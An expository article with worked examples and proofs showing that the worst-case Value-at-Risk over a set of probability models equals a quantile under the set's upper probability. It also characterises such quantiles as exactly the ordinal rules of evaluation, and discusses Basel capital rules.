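# Worst-case Value-at-Risk over a set of probability models, and quantiles under a non-additive capacity

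## What are Value-at-Risk, ambiguity and a capacity?

Value-at-Risk (VaR) measures how large a financial loss could be, and is widely used by banks, insurers and their supervisors. It is a quantile, the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with at most a chosen small probability, such as 5%. Computing it requires a probability model of the loss. Often several models are plausible and the evidence does not single one out, which economists call ambiguity. A cautious evaluator can then compute VaR under every plausible model and keep the largest value, the worst-case VaR. The worst-case VaR is also a quantile under a single capacity, a function that assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, as a probability does, but need not be additive.

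### Losses and quantiles

A loss X is a random amount for which larger values are worse; a negative value is a gain. Losses here are bounded. Given a probability model P, the exceedance probability of a level x is P(X > x), the chance that the loss comes out above x. It never rises as x grows. The Value-at-Risk at level α, for α strictly between 0 and 1, is the point at which it first reaches α or less:

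VaR_α(X) = inf{ x : P(X > x) ≤ α }

P(X > x) is right-continuous in x, so the infimum is attained and VaR is the smallest x with P(X > x) ≤ α. The level α is the tolerated probability of a loss greater than VaR. If P is correct, a bank with capital equal to VaR at level 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of losing more than its capital. Banking rules and many papers quote 1 − α instead, so "VaR at 99%" means α = 0.01.

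One small example illustrates all the definitions. A portfolio ends the year in one of four scenarios, with losses of 0, 10, 20 and 100 million. Two analysts have fitted models to the available data. They agree on a 90% chance of no loss but disagree about how to divide the remaining 10% among the other three outcomes.

| Loss x | Probability under P1 | Probability under P2 | P1(X > x) | P2(X > x) | Larger of the two |
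|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose α = 0.05. Under P1 the chance of losing more than 10 is 0.08, which is above α, and the chance of losing more than 20 is 0.03, which is below it, so VaR is 20. Under P2 the chance of losing more than 10 is 0.04, so VaR is 10.

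The definition above picks out what statisticians call the lower quantile. The upper quantile replaces "at most α" with "strictly below α":

inf{ x : P(X > x) < α }

The lower and upper quantiles agree unless the exceedance probability equals α over an interval of x. This happens under P2, where P2(X > x) = 0.04 for 10 ≤ x < 100, so at α = 0.04 the lower quantile is 10 and the upper quantile is 100. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, attribute VaR's lack of a single obvious definition to these intervals. They work with profits, where low values are bad, but after a change of sign their choice is the lower quantile used here. They also note that the natural estimate of a quantile, read off an ordered sample, does not converge when the lower and upper quantiles differ. With data drawn from P2 and α = 0.04, the estimated VaR would keep jumping between 10 and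 100 however large the sample grew.

The distinction between lower and upper quantiles matters when there are many models, though not for a single smooth distribution. In *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing*, Liu, Mao and Wang (2024) prove that the worst-case VaR equals a quantile under a capacity when lower quantiles are used, and give an example in which the corresponding statement for upper quantiles fails.

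Acerbi and Tasche describe two well-known defects that VaR has even when the probability model is not in dispute. First, VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. If the worst loss in the table rises from 100 to 1,000, VaR at level 0.05 stays at 20 under P1 and at 10 under P2. Second, the VaR of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts, so VaR may fail to encourage diversification. Expected Shortfall (ES), the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α, has neither defect and has replaced VaR in part of bank regulation.

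### Risk and ambiguity

Economists use the word risk when the odds of a gamble are known, as with the next toss of a coin that has already been tossed several thousand times. When the odds are unknown, as with a bent coin that nobody has tossed, they speak of uncertainty, ambiguity or "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight. Epstein (1999) draws the line roughly where the available information becomes too imprecise for a probability measure to summarise it, and credits an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with showing that the distinction is empirically meaningful. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories of beliefs that cannot be quantified by a Bayesian prior, which is a single probability that a decision-maker holds before seeing further evidence.

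A Bayesian would give P1 a weight q and P2 a weight 1 − q, and average them into a single model. In the example, the averaged chance of losing more than 10 is 0.04 + 0.04q. This exceeds 0.05 only when q exceeds 0.25, so VaR at level 0.05 is 10 for q up to 0.25 and 20 for larger q. The capital requirement therefore doubles once q passes 0.25, and the analysts may have no good grounds for deciding which side of 0.25 q lies on.

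The alternative is to use no weights. An ambiguity set is the set of probability models that the evaluator regards as possible, here P1 and P2. The worst-case VaR is the supremum of VaR over the models in the set, which for a finite set is the largest value. Wang and Ziegel (2018) study it as Max-VaR in *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation*. (They use "scenario" for a whole probability model, whereas in the table above it means one of the four outcomes.) At level 0.05 the worst-case VaR is 20, attained under P1. At level 0.03 it is 100, attained under P2, because a loss above 20 has probability exactly 0.03 under P1 but 0.04 under P2. So there may be no single worst model that an evaluator could use for every level, let alone for every portfolio.

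Wang and Ziegel give two reasons for looking at more than one model. The familiar one is that parameters come from limited data and the structure of the model may be wrong, so a robust evaluation should cover several plausible assumptions. The other applies even when the distribution of the loss is perfectly known. Two positions can have the same distribution although one loses heavily in a financial crisis and the other loses just as heavily in ordinary times, and a regulator worried about crises will not treat them alike. The regulator can tell them apart by looking at the distribution of each loss conditional on the state of the economy, and these conditional distributions then form the set of models. The mathematics of the maximum is the same in both cases.

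When ignorance is the reason for using the worst case, its appeal is that capital equal to the worst-case VaR keeps the probability of a larger loss at or below α under every model in the set. This guarantee does not apply if the true model lies outside the set. If the set is too broad, the worst-case VaR becomes uninformative. For example, adding to P1 and P2 a model that puts all its probability on the loss of 100 makes the worst-case VaR 100 at every level. A worst case also gives a barely credible model the same influence as a well-supported one, so the evaluator has to make all judgements about plausibility when deciding which models to admit.

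### Stress scenarios in financial regulation

Bank capital rules are the usual motivation in papers on worst-case VaR. National regulators base these rules on international standards set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Committee's market-risk standard contains worst cases, but mostly not of VaR.

The chapter on capital calculation in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks that use their own models with supervisory approval to compute ES at the 97.5th percentile (α = 0.025 in the convention used here) and calibrate it to a period of stress. Many risk factors (the prices, interest rates, credit spreads and volatilities that drive a portfolio's value) lack long histories, so the bank starts with a reduced set of factors that have them. It searches a record going back to at least 2007 for the twelve months in which its current portfolio would have lost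 the most, and computes ES from that period, weighting each observation equally. It then multiplies the result by the ratio of current ES with all factors to current ES with the reduced set, or by 1 if that ratio is below 1. The reduced set must account for at least 75% of the full ES on average, which limits the ratio to about 4/3.

Wang and Ziegel treat the distributions estimated from each twelve-month window of data as an ambiguity set, so the stressed ES is the largest ES over that set. When every risk factor has a long enough history, no scaling is needed, and the stress-adjusted figure is exactly a worst-case ES. They find another worst case in how the rules treat diversification. The rules average, with equal weights, the ES of the whole portfolio and the sum of separate ES figures for five classes of risk (interest rates, equities, foreign exchange, commodities and credit spreads).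 That sum equals the largest ES that any dependence between the classes could produce.

A plainer example is in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, whose formulas do not rely on a bank's own risk model. Correlations may rise or fall in a crisis, so the bank computes its capital requirement three times: with the prescribed correlations, with those correlations multiplied by 1.25 and capped at 100%, and with a lower set. The largest result is the requirement. This is a maximum over three models of dependence, but the quantity being maximised is an aggregate of weighted sensitivities to risk factors, not a quantile.

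Stress tests are looser still, because no formula takes the maximum of their results. The general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* require banks to run the tests and suggest replaying episodes such as the 1987 equity crash and the 2007–08 subprime crisis, or pushing correlations to the extremes of their historical range. Senior management reviews the results, and the bank uses them in its internal assessment of capital adequacy.

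The internal-models rules still use VaR in two ways. Banks measure default risk with a one-year VaR at the 99.9th percentile, and they check their models against actual results with a daily VaR at the 99th percentile. Neither use requires a maximum over models, although the default correlations must come from a ten-year period that includes a stressed one. Liu and colleagues write that the Basel framework explicitly requires banks to quantify risks "under many stressed probabilities", and Liu and Schied (2025), in *Lambda Value-at-Risk under ambiguity and risk sharing*, describe the framework in similar terms. This is a fair reading of the search for the worst twelve months. However, the committee's text refers to periods and correlations and does not prescribe a worst-case VaR, so the rules are better evidence that regulators reason by worst cases than that they use worst-case VaR in particular.

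As an example outside banking supervision, Wang and Ziegel cite the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which bases margin requirements on a portfolio's maximum loss over a list of hypothetical scenarios. This rule fits the definition of a worst-case VaR. If we treat each scenario as a model that gives that scenario probability one, the VaR under each model is the loss in its scenario at every level α, and the supremum over the list is the maximum loss.

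### Capacities

A capacity w assigns a number to every event. It assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the sure event, and its value never falls when an event is enlarged. Grigorova (2011), in *Stochastic dominance with respect to a capacity and risk measures*, traces the notion and its associated integral to the mathematician Gustave Choquet. Every probability is a capacity, but a capacity need not be additive, meaning that its values for two mutually exclusive events need not sum to its value for the event that one of them occurs. For example, taking square roots of probabilities can produce a capacity that is not additive. If two mutually exclusive events have probabilities 0.04 and 0.05, their capacities are 0.20 and about 0.22, which sum to about 0.42. The event that one of them occurs has probability 0.09, so its capacity is only 0.30.

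Ambiguity sets produce capacities of another sort. The upper probability v gives each event A its largest probability over the set:

v(A) = sup{ P(A) : P in the ambiguity set }

Some papers call the upper probability a sup-probability. In the example, the upper probabilities of exceeding 0, 10 and 20 are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04, as shown in the last column of the table. The event "loss 20" has upper probability 0.05, from P1, and the event "loss 100" has 0.04, from P2. The event "loss 20 or loss 100" has probability 0.08 under P1 and 0.04 under P2, so its upper probability is 0.08, less than the 0.09 that additivity would give. This happens because no single model attains both maxima.

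An upper probability can fall short of additivity in this way but never overshoot it. For any model P in the set, P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B), which is at most v(A) + v(B). Taking the supremum over P on the left gives

v(A or B) ≤ v(A) + v(B),

a property called subadditivity.

The lower probability u gives each event its smallest probability over the set. An event is least likely under the model that makes its complement most likely, so u follows from v:

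u(A) = 1 − v(not A)

Grigorova calls a capacity obtained in this way the dual of the original. In the example, the lower probability of "loss at most 20" is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. In general, the upper probability of a loss above x is at most α exactly when the lower probability of a loss of at most x is at least 1 − α, and Liu and Schied write the definition in both forms. The difference between u and v measures how much the models differ on an event. It is zero for "no loss", which has probability 0.90 under both models, and 0.05 for "loss 20", whose probability ranges from 0 to 0.05. Lower probabilities are also capacities, but they need not be subadditive. The lower probabilities of "loss 20" and "loss 100" are 0 and 0.03, which sum to less than the lower probability of their union, 0.04.

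Submodularity is a stronger demand than subadditivity. A capacity w is submodular if, for all events A and B,

w(A or B) + w(A and B) ≤ w(A) + w(B).

When A and B are disjoint, the second term is zero and the condition is just subadditivity, so it requires more than subadditivity only when the events overlap. The upper probability in the example satisfies the condition. Loss 20 is the only outcome to which P1 gives more probability than P2 does, and the excess of 0.05 equals the combined deficit on the losses of 10 and 100. Hence v(A) is P1(A) if A contains "loss 20" and P2(A) otherwise. If both events contain that outcome, or neither does, the inequality holds with equality because all four terms come from the same additive model. If only A contains it, the inequality holds if the part of B outside A is no more probable under P1 than under P2, which is true because that part does not contain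 "loss 20".

Every upper probability is subadditive, but some are not submodular. For an example, we can keep the four losses and replace the models with two others. The first gives probability one half to each of the losses 0 and 10, and the second gives probability one half to each of 20 and 100. Let A be "loss 0 or 20" and B be "loss 10 or 20". Each event has probability one half under both models, so the right-hand side of the inequality is 1. But "loss 0, 10 or 20" is certain under the first model, and "loss 20" has probability one half under the second, so the left-hand side is 1.5 and the inequality fails.

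The remaining definition is that of the Choquet integral, the counterpart of an expectation for a capacity. The expected value of a non-negative loss equals the area under its exceedance curve, the graph of P(X > x) against x. The Choquet integral puts the capacity in place of the probability:

∫ X dw = ∫ w(X > x) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity.

If X can be negative, the integral has a second term, the integral of w(X > x) − 1 over negative x. As with an expectation, adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the Choquet integral by that amount, and doubling every outcome doubles it. Unlike with an expectation, the integral of X + Y need not equal the sum of the separate integrals. It is at most that sum for every X and Y if and only if the capacity is submodular. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, used the integral to extend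 expected utility to non-additive beliefs. The extended theory can accommodate choices, such as those in Ellsberg's experiment, that are inconsistent with any additive probability.

For the four-scenario loss and its upper probability, the exceedance curve has height 0.10 between 0 and 10, 0.08 between 10 and 20, and 0.04 between 20 and 100. The Choquet integral is therefore 1.0 + 0.8 + 3.2 = 5.0. The expected loss is 4.2 under P1 and 4.6 under P2.

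## Why is the worst-case VaR a quantile under a capacity?

The definition of VaR uses a probability in only one place, to measure the event that the loss exceeds x. Any capacity w can take over this role, and the resulting number is a Choquet quantile:

VaR_α^w(X) = inf{ x : w(X > x) ≤ α }

For a bounded loss this number is finite. Once x reaches the largest possible loss, the event X > x is impossible and has capacity 0. When x is below every possible loss, the event is certain and has capacity 1.

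Liu, Mao and Wang proved that the worst-case VaR is the Choquet quantile for the upper probability v of the ambiguity set. For every bounded loss X and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

sup{ VaR_α^P(X) : P in the ambiguity set } = VaR_α^v(X).

On the left-hand side, the evaluator computes VaR under each model and keeps the largest value. On the right-hand side, the evaluator first gives each event its largest probability and then computes one quantile. The upper probability depends on neither the loss nor the level, so the same capacity applies to every portfolio and every α. The ambiguity set can be any non-empty set of models. It need not be finite, convex (contain all averages of its members), or closed (contain every model that its members approach).

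### Proof

The proof works with the acceptable levels, which for a model P are the values of x with P(X > x) ≤ α.

For any level x, v(X > x) is by definition the supremum of P(X > x) over the models. This supremum is at most α exactly when P(X > x) ≤ α under every model, so v(X > x) ≤ α if and only if x is acceptable under every model.

For a fixed model P, P(X > x) never rises as x grows, so every level above an acceptable level is also acceptable. The smallest acceptable level is the VaR under P, so the acceptable levels form a half-line that starts at the VaR and includes it.

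A level is acceptable under every model when it lies in all of these half-lines, which means that it is at least as large as every model's VaR. The smallest such level is the supremum of the VaRs. In symbols,

{ x : v(X > x) ≤ α } = ⋂ [VaR_α^P(X), ∞) = [sup VaR_α^P(X), ∞),

where the intersection and the supremum run over all P in the ambiguity set. The infimum of the set on the left is VaR_α^v(X), which proves the theorem.

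The proof makes almost no use of the fact that the models are probabilities. If they were capacities, some half-lines might not include their starting points, but the intersection would still start at the supremum. Liu and Schied therefore state the result for any class of capacities, and also for tolerated probabilities that increase with the loss. As a result, if a supervisor collects worst-case VaRs from several analysts with different ambiguity sets and keeps the largest, that number is also a quantile under a capacity, namely the upper probability over all the analysts' models.

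The same reasoning is familiar in optimisation, where a chance constraint requires a quantity to stay at or below a threshold with at least a given probability. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) explains that minimising this threshold amounts to minimising VaR, and that the robust version of the problem minimises the worst-case VaR. A threshold satisfies the robust constraint when it satisfies the ordinary constraint under every model, which is the condition in the first step of the proof.

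### The four-scenario example

In the four-scenario example at α = 0.05, the half-lines start at 20 under P1 and at 10 under P2, so their intersection starts at 20. The upper probability v gives the same answer, because v(X > 10) = 0.08 exceeds α and v(X > 20) = 0.04 does not.

P1 alone gives the worst-case VaR of X, but not of every position. Another position, Y, loses 50 in the scenario where X is 10 and nothing in the other three. This scenario has probability 0.02 under P1 and 0.06 under P2, so the VaR of Y is 0 under P1 and 50 under P2. The scenario's upper probability is 0.06, which exceeds 0.05, so the VaR of Y under v is also 50.

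| Loss | VaR under P1 | VaR under P2 | Worst-case VaR | VaR under v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Y | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A bank that chose P1 because it was the more severe model for X would hold no capital against Y. Neither model gives the worst-case VaR for both losses, but v does.

For a single loss, an ordinary probability outside the ambiguity set can replace v. For X, the model P3 assigns probabilities 0.90, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04 to the losses 0, 10, 20 and 100. The probability under P3 that X exceeds any given amount equals the upper probability, so the VaR of X under P3 equals the worst-case VaR of X at every level.

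Mao, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, construct such a distribution in general. Its value at each x is the smallest probability that any model gives to a loss of at most x. If some distribution is at least as severe as every model at every x, the result is a proper distribution, and its lower quantile at each level is the largest of the models' lower quantiles at that level. They present it as a robust model for simulation or for use with other risk measures.

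They also apply the method to 649 daily losses on Apple shares between 2019 and 2021, using the empirical distribution and fitted normal, t and logistic distributions as the four candidates. The combined curve has roughly four pieces, from different candidates. The normal distribution has the highest VaR for α between about 0.03 and 0.05, but its tail is too thin for it to remain highest when α is much smaller.

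A distribution built this way for one loss may not give the worst-case VaR of another. P3 gives probability 0.02 to the scenario in which Y loses 50, so the VaR of Y under P3 is 0, while the worst-case VaR of Y is 50.

No single probability can reproduce the worst-case VaR for all losses at all levels. A loss of 1 on an event A and 0 otherwise has a worst-case VaR of 1 for α below v(A) and 0 for α at or above v(A), so its worst-case VaRs determine v(A). A probability that reproduced these VaRs for every event A would have to equal v, which is impossible because v is not additive.

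Matching the worst case at one fixed level is easier. The probabilities 0.86, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04 for the four scenarios give the worst-case VaR of every loss at α = 0.05, because they assign an event more than 0.05 exactly when v does. However, both analysts put the chance of no loss at 0.90, so 0.86 does not represent either analyst's belief. These probabilities also fail at other levels. At α = 0.045, they give a VaR of 0 to a position that loses money only when X is 20, although that scenario has probability 0.05 under P1.

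### Averages, limits and infinite sets

The worst-case VaR depends on the ambiguity set only through the upper probability v, so adding a model can change it only if the model raises the upper probability of some event. An average of two models in the set gives each event a probability between the two original ones, so adding it cannot raise v or change the worst-case VaR. Mao and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for their combined distribution and note that, for risk measures in general, adding averages to the set can change the worst case.

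Some models that are not averages of the original ones, such as P3, also leave v unchanged when added to the set. P3 gives the loss of 10 probability 0.02, and the only average of P1 and P2 that does so is P1 itself, so P3 is not an average. But P3 gives no event a higher probability than v does. An evaluator who includes P3 and one who rejects it as implausible will therefore compute the same worst-case VaR for every portfolio at every level.

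The theorem also holds when no model in the set attains the worst case. Suppose the loss is certain to be 100 − 1/n under model n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The VaRs approach 100 but none reaches it, so their supremum is 100. The upper probability of a loss above x is 1 for every x below 100 and 0 at x = 100, so the VaR under v is also 100.

Infinite sets of models arise when a parameter can take any value in a range. In *Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, Peng, Yang and Yao (2018) assume that no single distribution describes the volatility of returns. They allow infinitely many distributions and use the worst-case VaR over them as their forecast, which they call G-VaR. In their experiments on the NASDAQ Composite and S&P 500 indices, G-VaR outperformed most established predictors. This is evidence that, at least for those two indices, a worst case over an infinite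 set can be a useful forecast and not just a very cautious one.

### Best cases and upper quantiles

The smallest VaR over the set is also useful because its distance from the largest shows how much a portfolio's VaR varies across the models. Han and Liu (2024), in *Robust Λ-quantiles and extremal distributions*, also give a behavioural reason for studying best cases, citing experiments in which people favour ambiguity when they feel knowledgeable about the subject.

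The best case has an equivalence of its own, with two changes: the lower probability u replaces v, and the upper quantile replaces the lower one. Write VaR⁺ for the upper quantile, which requires an exceedance probability strictly below α. Then

inf{ VaR⁺_α^P(X) : P in the ambiguity set } = VaR⁺_α^u(X).

The proof mirrors the earlier one. An infimum is strictly below α exactly when at least one number in the collection is strictly below α. So u(X > x) < α if and only if P(X > x) < α for at least one model. The levels that qualify under u are therefore the union of the models' half-lines, which starts at the infimum of their starting points. In the four-scenario example, the lower probabilities of exceeding 0, 10 and 20 are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.03. At α = 0.05, the upper quantile under u is therefore 10, the smaller of the models' upper quantiles, 20 and 10.

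A change of sign explains why both the quantile and the capacity have to change. The upper quantile of X at level α equals minus the lower quantile of −X at level 1 − α. Minimizing the upper quantile of X is therefore the same as maximizing the lower quantile of −X, so the worst-case theorem applies to −X. Rewriting the result in terms of X replaces v with u, because u(A) = 1 − v(not A).

The equivalence can fail if the evaluator uses the upper quantile instead. Suppose the loss is 100 if an event A occurs and 0 otherwise, α = 1/2, and model n gives A probability 1/2 − 1/n, for n = 3, 4, 5 and so on. Under every model, the probability of a loss above 0 is strictly below 1/2, so the upper quantile is 0, and the supremum of these quantiles is also 0. But v(A), the supremum of the probabilities 1/2 − 1/n, is exactly 1/2. Because this is not strictly below α, the upper quantile under v is 100.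 The lower quantile is 0 under every model and under v, because it only requires the probability of a larger loss to be at most 1/2.

The example works because taking a supremum preserves weak inequalities but not strict ones: numbers that are all strictly below α can have a supremum equal to α. Adding the limiting model, under which A has probability 1/2, restores the equivalence for upper quantiles because that model's upper quantile is 100. Whether the set contains its limits can therefore matter for upper quantiles, though it never does for lower ones.

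Han and Liu state that the worst-case upper quantile equals the upper quantile of the combined distribution if, at each x, some model attains the highest exceedance probability. A finite list of models always meets this condition, so two analysts with two models can use either definition. For infinite sets, Han and Liu give a counterexample like the one above, with a tolerated probability that varies with the loss.

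When no model attains the extreme, the quantile under the capacity is still a bound. Any error in VaR under v makes the worst case with upper quantiles too high, which is cautious, while any error in VaR under u makes the best case with lower quantiles too low. For example, if model n gives A probability 1/2 + 1/n, every model's lower quantile at α = 1/2 is 100, but u(A) = 1/2 and the lower quantile under u is 0. An evaluator who took this 0 for the best case would conclude that the capital requirement is 0 under some model, when it is 100 under all of them.

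These errors can be large, but for a given loss they occur at no more than countably many values of α. The worst-case upper quantile always lies between the lower and upper quantiles under v, and these differ only when v(X > x) equals α over an interval of x. In the example with 1/2 − 1/n, the worst-case upper quantile equals the upper quantile under v for every α other than 1/2. An evaluator who reports lower quantiles for the worst case avoids these errors.

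### Unbounded losses

Under many standard models, such as the normal distribution, the loss has no upper limit. The half-line argument still works for them, but the half-lines may have no point in common. If we follow Liu and Schied and define the infimum of an empty set as infinity, the theorem remains true, though both sides may be infinite.

Suppose that model n, for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., gives probability 0.02 to a loss of n and probability 0.98 to no loss. At α = 0.01 the VaR under model n is n, so the capital requirement is finite under each model, but the supremum over the models is infinite. The upper probability of exceeding x is 0.02 for every x ≥ 0, so no level is acceptable under v. The worst-case VaR at level 0.05 is also infinite for normal losses with mean zero if the ambiguity set places no upper limit on the standard deviation, because the upper probability of exceeding any positive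 x is then 1/2. If the standard deviation is at most 20, the worst-case VaR is about 32.9.

The missing property is continuity. Liu and Schied call a capacity continuous if its values tend to 0 along every sequence of events that shrinks to the impossible event. For a loss X that is always finite, the events X > 1, X > 2, X > 3, ... form such a sequence. Under each model, the probabilities of these events tend to 0 by the usual axioms of probability. But the speed can differ from model to model, and the supremum of these probabilities over an infinite set of models may not fall at all.

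If v is continuous, v(X > x) drops below any positive α as x grows, so the worst-case VaR is finite. The upper probability of a finite set of probability models is always continuous, because the largest of finitely many sequences that tend to 0 also tends to 0.

Continuity is sufficient for a finite worst-case VaR but not necessary. In the example with losses of n, every model's VaR at α = 0.05 is 0. The VaR under v is also 0, because 0.02 is within the tolerated probability. The combined distribution of Mao and colleagues does not exist here, because no finite loss has an exceedance curve that stays at 0.02 for all x. They assign the value infinity to a set that no distribution dominates, so their method gives infinity at both α = 0.01 and α = 0.05. They assume that a dominating distribution exists when they show that the two approaches are equal for VaR. The equivalence with a capacity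 does not need that assumption. It gives infinity at α = 0.01 and 0 at α = 0.05, matching the model-by-model calculation.

The best-case VaR can be minus infinity. This happens at every level if, for each n, model n makes a gain of n (a loss of −n) certain. The worst-case VaR cannot be minus infinity, because it is at least as large as the VaR under any one model in the set, which is finite.

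## Which rules of evaluation are quantiles under a capacity?

Every capacity has quantiles, not just the upper probability. Each quantile is a rule of evaluation, a function that assigns a number to every bounded loss. A rule of evaluation is a quantile under some capacity if and only if rescaling a loss by any increasing continuous function rescales its evaluation by the same function.

### Negligible events

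At a fixed level α, a Choquet quantile depends on its capacity w only through which events have capacity above α. We call an event A negligible if w(A) ≤ α. The quantile is the infimum of the values x for which the event "the loss exceeds x" is negligible. The impossible event is negligible, the sure event is not, and any event contained in a negligible event is also negligible.

A capacity with only two values carries the same information:

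w′(A) = 1 if w(A) > α, and w′(A) = 0 otherwise.

The Choquet integral of the loss X with respect to w′ is the quantile. For a non-negative loss, w′(X > x) is 1 until x reaches the quantile and 0 afterwards, so the area under the curve equals the quantile. If the loss can be negative, adding a constant makes it non-negative and raises both the integral and the quantile by that constant.

Conversely, any family of events that contains the impossible event, omits the sure event and contains every subset of its members defines a capacity w′, equal to 0 on the family and 1 elsewhere. The quantile under w′ at any level strictly between 0 and 1 is the rule that treats the events in the family as negligible. So the same rules can be described as quantiles at some level under some capacity, as Choquet integrals for two-valued capacities, or by families of negligible events closed under taking subsets.

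In the four-scenario example at α = 0.05, every event that includes "no loss" has an upper probability of at least 0.90, so none of them is negligible. The other events are as follows.

| Event | Upper probability v | Two-valued capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 10 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Loss 20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Loss 100 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Loss 10 or 20 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Loss 10 or 100 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Loss 20 or 100 | 0.08 | 1 |
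| Loss 10, 20 or 100 | 0.10 | 1 |

Apart from the impossible event, only "loss 20" and "loss 100" are negligible. The Choquet integral of X for the two-valued capacity is 20, which is the worst-case VaR, whereas the integral for v itself is 5.0.

The negligible events also give an explicit formula. An evaluator may disregard one negligible event and must then take the largest loss in the scenarios that remain. The quantile is the smallest number that the evaluator can reach in this way. For a position that loses z₀, z₁₀, z₂₀ and z₁₀₀ in the four scenarios (labelled by the value of X), the choice is between disregarding the third scenario and disregarding the fourth, so the worst-case VaR is

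max{ z₀, z₁₀, min(z₂₀, z₁₀₀) }.

On any finite list of scenarios, a Choquet quantile is a formula built only from maxima and minima. Marichal (2002) calls such formulas Boolean max-min functions in *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions*.

The level α has meaning only together with the capacity, because the two-valued capacity gives the same quantile at every level. Upper quantiles are also in the class, and for them an event A is negligible when w(A) < α. In the example, "loss 20" has upper probability exactly 0.05, so it would no longer be negligible under this test, and the formula would become max{ z₀, z₁₀, z₂₀ }.

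### Ordinality

Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of X above 5, up to a maximum of 50. The reinsurer's losses in the four scenarios are 0, 5, 15 and 50, and their worst-case VaR is 15. Applying the contract's terms to the original VaR of 20 also gives 15. The same does not hold for expected losses. Under P1 the expected value of X is 4.2, and applying the terms to 4.2 gives 0, but the reinsurer's expected loss is 2.35.

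A rule R is ordinal if, for every loss X and every increasing continuous function φ,

R(φ(X)) = φ(R(X)).

"Increasing" here allows flat stretches, such as the deductible and the cap in the reinsurance contract.

Every Choquet quantile is ordinal. If x is above R(X), then the event "X exceeds x" is negligible. It contains the event "φ(X) exceeds φ(x)", so R(φ(X)) is at most φ(x). If x is below R(X), then "X exceeds x" is not negligible, and φ(X) is at least φ(x) whenever X exceeds x, so R(φ(X)) is at least φ(x). Because φ is continuous, letting x approach R(X) from both sides gives R(φ(X)) = φ(R(X)).

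The converse came out of economics. *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles* (Chambers, 2007) studied how to combine many people's utilities into one social utility, with people in place of scenarios and groups of people in place of events. The paper required social utility to use the same units as individual utilities, which is a version of ordinality, and not to fall when no one's utility falls. Any rule that meets both conditions is a quantile with respect to a possibly non-additive set function on groups, and it also has a Choquet form and a minimax form. One example is the rule that judges a society by its worst-off member. An earlier working paper, *Quantiles and Medians* (2005), found that increasing, concave rescalings, such as a cap on liability, are enough for the same conclusion.

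Candeal and Induráin (2015), in *Comparison meaningful operators and ordinal invariant preferences*, trace a parallel result to Ovchinnikov and Dukhovny, who assumed continuity where Chambers assumed monotonicity. Candeal and Induráin start from a ranking of positions and assume that it is continuous, that it does not change when the same strictly increasing function rescales both positions, and that it never ranks two positions equally when one is larger in every scenario. Such a ranking can also be represented by a Choquet integral for a two-valued capacity.

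Liu, Mao and Wang prove that a rule on bounded losses is ordinal if and only if it is a Choquet quantile. They need not assume continuity or monotonicity separately, because φ may have flat stretches. For example, a rule could assign the maximum loss to positions with at most two different outcomes and the minimum loss to all others. This rule commutes with every strictly increasing function, since such functions never change the number of different outcomes. But it is not monotone. It assigns 0 to X and 100 to a position that loses 100 in the fourth scenario and nothing in the others, although X is at least as large in every scenario. The rule does not commute with a deductible of 20, which is flat for losses up to 20. The deductible turns X into a position with outcomes 0 and 80, to which the rule assigns 80, whereas applying the deductible to the original value of 0 gives 0.

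### Proof that ordinality is enough

The proof recovers the capacity from the simplest losses and then shows that it determines the evaluation of all the others.

Let R be an ordinal rule. Taking φ to be constant shows that R evaluates a sure loss of c at c. For an event A, let w(A) be the evaluation of the loss that is 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. Now let φ square numbers between 0 and 1, send negative numbers to 0 and send numbers above 1 to 1. This φ leaves the loss unchanged, so w(A) = φ(w(A)). Since φ leaves only the numbers 0 and 1 unchanged, w(A) must be 0 or 1. It is 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the sure event, because the losses for these events are constant.

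To show that w never falls when an event grows, suppose A is contained in B, and let Z be 2 on A, 1 on the rest of B and 0 elsewhere. The 0–1 loss for B is Z capped at 1, and the 0–1 loss for A is the amount by which Z exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. Both are increasing continuous functions of Z. By ordinality, w(B) is R(Z) limited to the range from 0 to 1, and w(A) is R(Z) − 1 limited to the same range. Therefore w(A) is at most w(B), so w is a capacity.

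For a general loss X and a number c, the 0–1 loss for "X exceeds c" jumps at c, so it is not a continuous function of X. But both losses are continuous functions of a third loss, Y, which equals X when X is at most c and X + 1 when X is above c. Y never falls strictly between c and c + 1. The function that recovers X from Y leaves values up to c unchanged, equals c between c and c + 1, and subtracts 1 from larger values. The function that gives the 0–1 loss is 0 up to c, rises linearly to 1 at c + 1, and stays at 1 after that.

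By ordinality, w(X > c) is the height of the ramp at R(Y). That height must be 0 or 1, so R(Y) is either at most c or at least c + 1. In the former case w(X > c) = 0, and closing the gap gives R(X) ≤ c. In the latter w(X > c) = 1 and R(X) ≥ c. Since this holds for every c,

R(X) = inf{ c : w(X > c) = 0 },

which is a quantile under w.

### Rules that depend on one probability law

The theorem does not involve a probability, but a bank with a single model P may want its evaluation to depend only on the distribution of the loss under P. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, prove that an ordinal rule that depends only on this distribution is an ordinary lower or upper quantile under P. They assume that P is atomless, meaning that any event of positive probability can be split into smaller events with any probabilities that add up to its own.

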